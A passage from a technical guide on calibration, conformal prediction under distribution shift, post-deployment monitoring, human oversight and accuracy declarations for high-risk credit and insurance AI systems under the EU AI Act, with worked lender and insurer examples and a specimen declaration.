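The loss is limited because a method's error probability can rise by no more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting phishing emails, uses this limit. For the lender, the distance is 5 percentage points when measured only over scores and outcomes, and the coverage of its sets falls from 95% to 90%, the full amount the limit allows. The limit is less useful for planning, because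 a provider rarely knows in advance how much the population will change.

Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is used on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested prediction sets with a 90% coverage target from five models of chronic kidney disease. On test patients from the original data, four of the five models reached the target, with coverage between 91.8% and 98.4%, and the fifth reached 80.3%. On a demonstration set of hospital records from elsewhere, coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7%. Picking one of the two outcomes at random would have given about 50%. The result shows that a coverage figure from one hospital can be far too high for another, but it doesn't show what a typical provider should expect, because the demonstration set was a deliberate stress test.

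### Reweighting for a change in customers

In *covariate shift*, the mix of customers changes but each kind of customer still has similar outcomes. The insurer's intervals cover 92% of the larger group of customers and 82% of the smaller. If the smaller group grows from a fifth to half of all customers, overall coverage falls from 90% to 87%.

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a remedy called *weighted conformal prediction* in 2019, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) summarises it. The provider weights each calibration customer by their group's current share of customers divided by its share of the calibration set. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the larger group and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the smaller one. The provider sorts the errors as before, but picks the one at which the running sum of weights reaches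 90% of the total, which includes the new customer's weight. The uneven weights make the result less stable, so 1,000 calibration customers give about the same reliability as 640 unweighted ones.

According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the proof assumes that the relationship between characteristics and outcomes is unchanged, and that every kind of customer the system will handle could also have appeared in the calibration set. The weights must also be correct. They are easy to calculate for two groups, but with dozens of characteristics the provider has to estimate them, and the exact guarantee no longer holds.

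If the provider doesn't know the new mix, it can try to infer which group each case belongs to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested three methods on varying mixtures of 26 domains. All three kept their target coverage in every mixture, whereas standard conformal prediction fell short in some. Preparing for the worst possible mixture also met the target, but it covered far more cases than necessary. The tests only mixed known groups in new proportions, so they don't show how the methods would handle a new kind of customer.

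None of this would help the lender in the recession, because its applicants look the same as before and every weight therefore equals 1. A related correction, for *label shift*, assumes that the overall default rate has changed but that defaulters and repayers each still look as they did. If the provider estimated the new default rate from the scores alone, it would conclude that the rate was still 5%, because the share of applicants scoring 17% hasn't changed. Even with the true rate of 10%, the correction would raise the two scores to about 30% and 4%, when the actual default rates are 34% and 4%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) instead treats a change in the default rate as one possible explanation and tests whether the data fit it.

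Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, allows both the inputs and their relationship with outcomes to change, and tries to estimate the change from new inputs without outcomes. One version of the method only reweights the calibration cases, while another also adjusts the model's predictions. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, the extra adjustment made prediction sets about 30% shorter while keeping coverage close to the target. When the new inputs contained little information about the change in outcomes, the adjustment could greatly reduce coverage. It brought no consistent benefit on real data. The lender's recession is the extreme case, because the inputs contain no information about the change.

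### Adaptive intervals and long-run averages

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, learns from outcomes as they arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes the principle, which is to adjust the intended miss rate according to whether recent intervals contained the true outcome. The standard update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

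where α is the miss rate the provider wants, αₜ is the one for which the system currently builds its intervals, and γ is the step size. The last term, missₜ, is 1 if the latest interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.1 points. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so αₜ stops drifting only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

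The method needs no assumption about how the data change. Adding up the updates shows that, over *T* outcomes, the gap between the actual and intended miss rates equals the net change in αₜ divided by γ*T*. But αₜ can't go far below 0, where intervals include every amount and never miss, or far above 1, where they are empty and always miss. If it starts at 10%, its net change is at most 0.91. The gap is then at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.91 points after 10,000. A step size γ of 0.05 would reduce the first figure to 1.9 points, but a single miss would then move αₜ by 4.5 points and interval widths would change abruptly.

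Average coverage of 90% is a weaker guarantee than 90% coverage in each period. If coverage is 95% in eight months of the year and 80% in the other four, the average is still 90%, but customers' outcomes in the four worse months are twice as likely to fall outside their intervals as the declared figure implies. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance, so a provider that uses this method should report coverage for each quarter, including the worst.

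Each quarterly report should include the width of the prediction intervals as well as their coverage, because an adaptive system maintains coverage in a bad year by widening its intervals, perhaps from €5,000 to €8,000.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Adaptive methods suit forecasts whose outcomes arrive within hours or days. A default within twelve months takes up to a year to observe, and the insurer learns a customer's full annual claims only after the year ends. If 1,000 results arrive together in January, adaptive inference is little more than annual recalibration.

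Delay can also make the method overcorrect because, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains, the system may issue several more predictions before the effect of an adjustment shows. In one of the paper's data sets, which covers consumer complaints, the outcomes for a single day's cases arrive on different days. The method scales each update by the share of that day's outcomes it contains, so the updates add up to one full step.

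Other recent papers offer guarantees that allow for delayed outcomes, but the delay weakens them. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows outcomes to arrive up to *D* rounds late and discards any that take longer. The terms in its guarantee that depend on the step size become *D* times as large, or twelve times as large with monthly rounds and a one-year delay. This extension is theoretical, and the paper's experiments use a delay of one round. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proposes running one copy of its method for each round of delay, with the copies taking turns. With twelve copies, its upper bound on expected loss in excess of the best fixed choice in hindsight would be about 2.3 times as high.

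Such methods can keep a system stable until loan outcomes are known, but they can't reveal a recession before borrowers start to miss payments. The provider's best early evidence is probably arrears. If twice as many borrowers as usual are a month behind on payments three months into their loans, the provider has reason to doubt the stated probabilities long before the loans count as defaults. It should compare each set of loans with earlier loans at the same age, because newer loans have had less time to fall into arrears.

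### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender that refuses everyone with a 17% score never learns which of them would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises research on this *selective labels* problem, which biases any evaluation that uses only the accepted cases. The lender can no longer calculate most of the declared metrics. It cannot estimate AUROC from the outcomes of the 8,000 approved applicants because they all have the same 2% score. It cannot calculate the false positive rate because the data exclude every good borrower it wrongly refused.

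After the recession, the lender sees 320 defaults among the people it approved. Anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 people it refused might have defaulted if approved, so without further assumptions the false negative rate could be anything from 14% to 100%. The lender can check only whether approved applicants with a predicted default risk of 2% still default at that rate.

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which uses data on accepted applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that the assumption behind this held only under narrow conditions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) offers a more careful version. Its method labels only those refused applicants for whom a simple, well-calibrated model makes confident predictions, adds more presumed defaulters than presumed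 repayers, and trains the final scoring model with a different algorithm. This may produce a better model, but the labels are still predictions, so a provider shouldn't count them as observed outcomes when it measures accuracy.

To see real outcomes, the lender would have to approve some people it would normally refuse. If it approved a random 200 of the 2,000 applicants with a 17% score, it would expect 34 defaults, and the observed rate would have a margin of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 17% from 34%. The lender could also re-estimate the error rates by counting each of these applicants ten times. It would have to bear the extra losses and check that consumer credit law allows the practice. If the lender decides against this, the provider should disclose that nobody can verify the declared error rates while the system is in use.

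The problem can also affect the original test. If the provider tested the model only on past approved loans, the results may not hold for all applicants.

### When recalibration counts as a substantial modification

Once the provider knows about the recession, the obvious fix is to change 17% to 34% and 2% to 4%. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

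An unplanned recalibration could meet this test. It changes the declared accuracy, and it can change decisions even though the ranking of applicants stays the same. A lender with a 10% threshold would refuse the same people as before, but one with a 3% threshold would go from refusing 2,000 applicants to refusing all 10,000. Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that a repair doesn't "affect" compliance because it restores it.

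Providers can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This rule would suit adaptive conformal inference if the documentation specifies the update rule, the step size and the limits on how far the intervals may change. A model that its provider recalibrates by hand once a year doesn't really "continue to learn", but a planned recalibration still falls outside the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23). Annex IV requires details of any planned changes, the measures that will keep the system compliant, and the related test reports. The instructions for use must also describe the changes.

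CERRE, the think tank that also published Schnurr's paper, discusses a similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series it belongs to.) A hospital system estimates patients' surgical risk, and its provider recalibrates it on newer patients under a change plan declared in advance. CERRE considers this unlikely to be a substantial modification. However, a second system uses the risk scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward, and it may perform worse after the update even though nobody has changed it. Updating a credit model can have the same effect if lenders feed its scores into their own pricing or approval software, so the provider should warn them before changing the scores.

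CERRE is less certain about routine retraining on the latest year of data, which might shift performance between demographic groups, and about customers who adjust a cut-off through the supplier's own settings. It wants the European Commission to publish criteria and examples, with numerical thresholds where feasible. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026 and does not appear to have published them by early December.

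If a lender recalibrates the scores itself and the change is a substantial modification, the lender becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider can reduce this risk by including local recalibration in its plan and specifying a procedure and limits for it.

Each recalibration also requires a new test. Recalibrating creates a new conformal procedure, as *ConformalGuard* notes, so the old coverage result no longer describes the system. The provider should test on recent cases that were not used in the recalibration, and record the version, date and data beside the new figures.

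### A monitoring plan with triggers

The plan below is for a lender that receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses applicants who score 10% or more, except for 200 whom it approves at random. The Act does not set limits like those in the plan, which are wide enough that results would rarely exceed them by chance alone. The arrears figure is an assumption.

| What to check | How often | Expected result | Trigger | Response |
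|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants scoring 17% | Monthly | 20% of about 830 | Below 16% or above 24% | Look for data faults and changes in who applies |
| Approved applicants with a 2% score who are a month in arrears after three months | Quarterly | 20 of 2,000 | More than 33 | Warn the lender that the scores may understate risk, and investigate |
| Defaults within a year among the same applicants | Quarterly, once the year is complete | 40 of 2,000 | Fewer than 23 or more than 58 | Recalibrate under the plan, retest and update the declaration |
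| Defaults among the randomly approved applicants | Yearly, once the year is complete | 34 of 200 | Fewer than 19 or more than 50 | Recalibrate, and estimate AUROC and the error rates again |

If defaults doubled, they would exceed the quarterly check's limit about 99% of the time. If they rose by half, they would exceed it in only about 60% of quarters, so the provider should also look at several quarters together. A system still performing as declared would set off a false alarm in roughly one year in ten. The provider should repeat the checks for relevant groups of people when there are enough cases, with wider limits to allow for the extra tests.

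For the health insurer, the equivalent checks are coverage and average interval width. With 1,000 calibration customers and 1,000 new results, coverage below 86% would be a reasonable trigger, because it would rarely fall that low by chance. An increase of more than 20% in average width could be another trigger.

A trigger should lead to an investigation before any recalibration. A sudden rise in scores of 17% might occur because a lender has started entering monthly income in the annual income field, and recalibrating on that data would build the mistake into the model. The plan should therefore name an investigator, set a deadline, and specify when lenders should stop relying on the scores during the investigation.

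## Explaining uncertainty to the people who use the system

A loan officer who sees "17% chance of default" has to decide what to do about one applicant. Even a well-tested probability can lead to bad decisions if the officer misunderstands it, ignores it or trusts it too much.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

*Article 14* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable these overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

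A probability or interval for each case helps people mainly with interpreting and overriding the system's output. An officer who sees 17% for one applicant and 2% for another knows which application to read more closely. An underwriter can tell from an interval of €600 to €5,400 that a forecast of €3,000 is rough.

Neither can replace the declared overall level of accuracy, because overseers also need to know how often the system is wrong. Defaulters with a 2% score look safe on the screen, and the officer can learn how common they are only from the declared false negative rate of 32%.

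The duty concerning automation bias is unusual because it concerns someone else's thinking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Even if a provider writes a clear warning, an officer with three minutes per application may have no time to act on it.

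In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) suggests building in a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust the system too much. The lender's software could occasionally show a 2% score for a practice applicant with a long record of missed payments and check whether the officer objects. The guide also recommends training that ends with an assessment. The JRC expects the future standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight works, "involving natural persons as required".

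A provider who runs such a test has to define over-reliance first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures how often users switch to the AI's answer when they initially disagree with it and it is wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measures the percentage of all tasks in which a correct first answer becomes wrong after bad advice. Suppose officers decide 200 practice cases, the AI wrongly contradicts them in 40, and they switch to its answer in 10 of those. Over-reliance is 25% on the first definition and 5% on the second.

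### Whether prediction sets improve decisions

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which was preregistered and recruited 450 members of the public for its main experiment. Each person did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. One group worked alone, a second always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which were shorter when the model was more certain. The two kinds of set contained the correct answer about equally often, and participants were told how often.

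People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three-answer sets on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three-answer sets. They were also more accurate than people without help, but not consistently faster.

The main experiment couldn't separate two possible causes of the gain. Conformal sets vary in size and so signal uncertainty, but they were also shorter on average, with between 1.7 and 2.5 answers instead of three. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but lengthened the conformal sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. A provider therefore can't use its coverage figure to predict how much its sets will help people.

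People with the model's help still did worse on the emotion task than the model alone, which was right 67.2% of the time. The same was true for classifying names. On photographs, people with the model's help did better than the model alone, although they tended to do worse with help than without it on objects that the model recognised poorly.

These results are encouraging for systems that choose among 10 or 20 possible answers. They are less informative about loans, where there are only two outcomes and the officer has professional knowledge. Experts may also object to what a set contains. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with labels from several experts for each image, and found that the sets reliably covered the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

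### Whether the help reaches every group

A provider who finds lower coverage for one group can equalise coverage by calibrating each group separately. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how this affects people's decisions. The 600 participants each answered 50 questions and were randomly given no help, ordinary conformal sets, conformal sets with equal coverage for each group, or a simpler kind of set that isn't conformal. The target coverage for all the sets was 90%.

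The groups were the people shown or described in the questions. To measure unequal benefit, the researchers calculated how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer for each group, then divided the largest figure by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Groups compared | Gap in average set size, ordinary and equal-coverage sets | Ratio of benefits, ordinary and equal-coverage sets |
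|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Four age categories | 0.75 and 3.16 | 1.26 and 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Women and men | 0.03 and 0.43 | 1.12 and 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice recording | Women and men | 0.07 and 0.71 | 1.01 and 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefits less equal across groups. To raise coverage for a group for which the model is less accurate, the method must add more answers to that group's sets, and longer sets are less helpful. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The fall was not statistically significant, nor were several other results for single groups, but the benefits became less equal in all three tasks.

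Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead. Their own data suggest this doesn't always work. On the biographies, the average size of the simpler sets differed by only 0.01 between women and men, yet the benefits were about as unequal as with equal coverage, with a ratio of 1.34.

Article 13 and Annex IV concern the system's accuracy for specific groups, so a provider may still have good reason to report coverage for each group. But it shouldn't present equal coverage as evidence that the people using the system will make equally good decisions about everyone, because showing that requires a test with users.

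### Trials of stated confidence

Experiments with percentages and other confidence signals mostly find that people notice them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions. The ratings were about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the uncertainty did not change these ratings.

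It is less clear whether communicating uncertainty helps people make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reviews research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad. In a question-answering experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

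People can also fail to benefit from an overall accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

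The level of detail at which uncertainty is shown also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on answers from language models. Marking uncertainty on individual *tokens* (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking the answer, which is a form of automation bias.

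With practice, participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to adjust for an AI's biases when predicting from its stated confidence whether its answer was correct. Loan officers would find this harder because they wait up to a year to learn the outcome of each decision. The provider could train them on past loans with known outcomes, so that in one afternoon they could see what happened to 100 applicants with a 17% score.

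A study reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that people can perform better when an AI appears more confident than it should be. A provider can't lawfully display inflated probabilities to get this benefit, because Article 13(2) requires correct information and recital 74 discourages misleading statements.

There is little evidence on intervals for amounts, since both trials by Cresswell and colleagues covered only classification. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested "interval-based" explanations of house price forecasts, but these were *counterfactual* explanations, which describe how the forecast would change if the house were different. They made people more likely to let the AI set the price, though not when some of the house's details were hidden. The health insurer can't tell from this result whether underwriters would make better decisions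 with a range of €600 to €5,400.

### What a decision-maker needs for one case

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that coverage guarantees don't match what people need when they decide about a single case. Coverage is an average over many cases, but a doctor or loan officer wants to know how reliable the prediction is for a particular patient or applicant. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without making assumptions or producing sets too wide to be useful.

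They also object that a set doesn't show how likely each of its members is. With a calibrated probability, the lender can refuse anyone above the threshold that its costs imply. Someone who has only a prediction set has no comparable rule for minimising average losses. Hullman and colleagues describe several things people might do instead, such as checking whether their own first guess is in the set or treating all its members as equally likely.

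The lender's 90% sets contain only "will repay" for every applicant, so a loan officer can't tell from them which applicants have a 17% risk of default and which have a 2% risk. An officer who takes the sets literally will assume that nobody defaults, and one who allows for the stated 10% error will assume that everyone has a 10% risk.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that prediction sets are the right format for a cautious decision-maker who wants a guarantee that the result will be no worse than some level with, say, 96% probability. Given only a set that contains the true outcome with that probability, the best policy is to find the worst outcome in the set for each possible action and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

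With a 96% target, the lender's model gives both outcomes for the 17% group and only "will repay" for the others. Since a default is worse than a lost customer, the cautious rule refuses the 17% group and approves the others, which is sensible for many lenders. But the rule would do the same if a default were only three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even though approving the 17% group would then cost less on average. With a 90% target, the rule would approve everyone. The proof is therefore more useful to someone who must avoid a disaster in each case, such as a surgeon, than to a lender who can spread losses over 10,000 loans.

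*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) offers another reply by deriving the best decision rule for someone who knows only the coverage and wants to limit expected loss in the worst case consistent with that coverage. It also notes that acting on calibrated forecasts is optimal for people who care about average results, which supports Hullman and colleagues on the lender's case.

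The third objection applies to probabilities as well as sets. People often have relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants with a 17% score have just lost their jobs, the model's data doesn't include this, and half of them will default. The other 1,800 then have a default rate of about 13%. The 17% score is calibrated, but an officer who has asked about employment should not use it for either group.

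*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the person's initial set of plausible answers with the AI's information into a joint set. It includes safeguards to limit the harm the AI does to initially correct judgements. The method requires officers to record their own view before they see the score, which would also reduce automation bias but takes time.

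Hullman and colleagues allow that prediction sets can be useful. A long set can prompt a doctor to consider more diagnoses, and its length can be informative even if the exact guarantee fails. But they point out that the measured benefits over simpler displays are small, with a largest advantage of only 4 percentage points in one image-labelling study. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, the provider should show the calibrated probability. Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the user needs a shortlist.

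### Common misreadings and how to word the figures

Even specialists misread coverage. Bellotti and Zhao, for example, explain a 95% set as a 95% probability for one patient, and Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that call conformal sets "personalized" or "individualized". Providers should therefore put the correct interpretation on the screen as well as in the instructions for use.

| What the user sees | Misreading | Correct wording |
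|---|---|---|
| Claims of €600 to €5,400, with 90% coverage | "We are 90% sure about this customer." | "About 90% of customers' claims fall within their ranges. The share may be higher or lower for customers like this one." |
| The same range | "The expected cost, which sets the premium, is between €600 and €5,400." | "This range is for what the customer may actually claim. It is not a margin of error for the average claims of similar customers." |
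| A set containing both "will repay" and "will default" | "The chance of default is about 50%." | "The system can't rule out either outcome at the chosen coverage level. It estimates the chance of default at 17%." |
| False negative rate of 32% (28% to 36%) | "This applicant's risk could be 4 points higher or lower." | "The system missed 32% of defaulters in testing. The range reflects the limited number of defaulters tested and doesn't describe any one applicant." |
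| Chance of default: 17% | "This applicant's own risk is exactly 17%." | "About 17 in 100 tested applicants with this score defaulted. Some had a higher risk than others." |

The first misreading can cause harm. In the health insurer's smaller group of customers, coverage was only 82%, so an underwriter who was "90% sure" about one of them would put the chance of a miss at 10% when it was 18%.

The basic coverage guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. The instructions should therefore give both the number of calibration cases and the likely range of actual coverage.

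Users also need to know what to do with an ambiguous result. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer, gives an example. If a patient's prediction set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the measurements aren't enough to tell whether the treatment will work. The doctor should then monitor the patient more closely or order more tests, rather than conclude that the treatment will fail.

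### When to send uncertain cases to a person

Many providers plan to let the system decide clear cases and refer the rest to a human. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a typical rule, which accepts the prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. Referral helps only if the reviewer decides the referred cases better than the system would, and by enough to justify the cost.

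Suppose the lender automatically approves applicants with a 2% score and sends the 2,000 with a 17% score to loan officers. Officers who ask for payslips and bank statements might refuse 240 of the 340 future defaulters and 660 of the 1,660 good borrowers. Officers with no useful information might do no better than tossing a coin. If a missed default is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the results are as follows:

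| Treatment of the 17% group | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved, including 160 with a 2% score | Total cost, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 1,660 | 160 | 3,100 |
| Informed officers decide | 660 | 260 | 3,000 |
| Coin toss | 830 | 330 | 3,800 |

Even the informed officers prevent the equivalent of just 100 wrongful refusals in 2,000 reviews, so the reviews are worthwhile only if the burden of each one is less than a twentieth of the harm of a wrongful refusal.

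Reviewers often struggle with the same cases as the model. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were also less accurate on questions where the model produced longer sets. Referral works best when the reviewer can obtain new information, such as another medical test.

In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a model's top prediction was wrong, the conformal set still contained the correct label 79.7% of the time. In both of the paper's patient examples, the set had three labels and a doctor would still have had to pick the right one, so the paper's term for these cases, "rescued", overstates the benefit.

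A provider whose system refers cases must declare both the share it refers and the error rate on the rest, since neither figure is very informative without the other. The lender's system refers 20% of its 10,000 applicants. Of the 8,000 it decides itself, 160 default, so its error rate is 2%. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for ear infections, similarly recommends that diagnostic studies report how often the system gives an uncertain output.

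The claim "98% accurate on the cases it decides" would be true but misleading, because the system approves all 160 defaulters among those cases. The provider should give separate counts for each kind of error and say that the 160 are 32% of all defaulters.

It should also show how the two figures change with the referral threshold. The detailed model, which splits the 17% group into people at 30% and people at 4%, could refer only the 1,000 applicants at 30%, and the error rate on the rest would be 2.2%. Referring the 4% group as well would double the officers' work and reduce the error rate only to 2.0%.

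Coverage doesn't give the error rate on the cases a system decides itself. If a yes-or-no system has 90% coverage and refers every case whose prediction set contains both outcomes, all the misses fall among the cases it decides, because a set with both outcomes always includes the correct one. When it refers 40% of cases, its error rate on the remaining 60% is 10/60, or about 17%, rather than the 10% someone might infer from the declared coverage.

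Showing that an error rate is very low takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1% of severe cases, a provider needs 299 such cases without a single mistake. For a 5% limit, 59 are enough. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests several claims at once, which requires even more cases. It could certify an overall limit of 5% in two of three medical imaging settings, but 1% in none.

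Finally, the provider should report both figures for each relevant group. In the earlier comparison of two groups of applicants, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second had a 17% score. If manual review adds two weeks to an application, the second group would face that delay three times as often.

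## A worked accuracy declaration and how to check it

Most of the figures in the credit-default model's accuracy declaration come from the test on 10,000 applicants. The accuracy declaration is separate from the EU declaration of conformity, which is the signed statement that a system meets the Act's requirements. The section "Choosing and measuring accuracy metrics for a probability forecaster" explains the metrics.

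### A specimen entry for the instructions for use

The entry below is written directly to the lender. Its dates, version number and age groups are invented, but the age groups add up to the same 10,000 applicants as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Default model, version 2.1. Entry dated 1 March 2028. |
| Purpose | Estimates the chance that an applicant will default within 12 months, to help you decide whom to approve. "Default" means a payment more than 90 days late. |
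| Population | Adults applying for an unsecured personal loan. Do not use the model for mortgages or business loans. |
| Test data | 10,000 applications from 10,000 people, of whom 500 defaulted. The loans date from 2026, and we followed each for 12 months. We did not use them to train or adjust the model. Everyone in the test received a loan, so results may be less reliable for people whom lenders would have turned away. |
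| What a score means | Of 2,000 people scoring 17%, 17% defaulted (±1.6 points). Of 8,000 scoring 2%, 2% defaulted (±0.3 points). People with the same score do not all have the same risk. |
| Accuracy of the probabilities | Brier score 0.0439; lower is better. Giving everyone the average risk of 5% would score 0.0475. The improvement is 0.0036 (±0.0008). |
| Ranking of applicants | AUROC 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77). Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. |
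| Errors if you refuse scores of 10% or more | You would refuse 17.5% of people who would repay (±0.8 points) and approve 32% of people who would default (28% to 36%). Of the people you refuse, 17% would have defaulted (±1.6 points). Any threshold above 2% and up to 17% gives the same results. |
| Errors if you refuse scores of 20% or more | You would refuse nobody and approve every defaulter. |
| Expected accuracy | As in testing, while about 5% of applicants default and the mix of applicants stays similar. |
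| Conditions that lower accuracy | If default rates double, as they might in a recession, a score of 17% will mean about 34% and a score of 2% about 4%. Entering monthly income in the annual income field makes scores too high. |
| Maintenance | Send us repayment results every quarter. We review the calibration yearly and will tell you before any score changes. |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They reflect the limited number of people tested and do not describe any one applicant. The results by age, at a threshold of 10%, are:

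| Age | People tested | Defaulted | Default rate at a score of 17% | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1,000 | 80 | 17% (±3.7 points) | 36% (±3 points) | 15% (7% to 23%) |
| 25 to 74 | 8,900 | 415 | 17% (±1.9 points) | 15.5% (±0.8 points) | 35% (31% to 40%) |
| 75 and over | 100 | 5 | Too few to measure | 18% (10% to 26%) | Too few to measure |

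A provider would probably be most tempted to leave out the age table. A score of 17% means the same for the two larger groups, but the lender would refuse good borrowers under 25 more than twice as often as those aged 25 to 74, because more of the younger applicants get that score. In the oldest group, the lender would approve two of the five defaulters. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 5% and 85%, so printing "40%" would mislead. In a real entry, the provider would also report results for women and men, and disclose if it had no data on ethnic origin.

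### What the technical documentation adds

The lender needs to know how well the model works. An authority also needs to know why the provider measured performance this way and whether it ran the test as described.

The provider reports calibration because the model outputs probabilities, and error rates because lenders use those probabilities to approve or refuse people. The threshold is harder to justify. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed default is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the provider should explain in the file how it chose that ratio. If it compared the lender's average loss on a bad loan with its profit on a good one, it left out the harm to the person refused. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want documentation to include such value judgements and how the provider turned them into weights, as well as the weights themselves.

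Annex IV, in the European Commission's online edition, also requires the file to state what the system is "designed to optimise for" and which trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. If the provider could have improved the Brier score by splitting the 17% group by neighbourhood, but decided against it because neighbourhood might be a proxy for ethnic origin, the file should record that decision.

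The test evidence includes logs as well as signed reports, so the authority can see if, for example, the provider made six test runs and declared only the best one. The file should also contain the dated test plan, with the pass marks the provider set under Article 9(8).

AESIA accepts trivial baselines, such as the constant forecast or always predicting the more common outcome, but recommends that they not be the only comparison. For a credit model, the obvious addition is a conventional scorecard, tested on the same applicants after the same data preparation. AESIA also wants providers to keep a history of every accuracy figure they have given to users, which would show whether version 2.1 is better than version 2.0.

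Finally, the file lists the harmonised standards the provider applied. As long as none covers accuracy, the provider has to describe its own solutions in detail and name any other standards it used. Smaller firms may present this information in a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. But the documentation must still contain every applicable element of Annex IV, according to the Digital Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute.

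### A one-sentence declaration beside the duties

Suppose the provider declares only that "probabilities are calibrated and intervals have 90% coverage." Both claims could be true even of the constant model that gives everyone a 5% chance of default.

| Duty | What the sentence supplies | What is missing | What would fill the gap |
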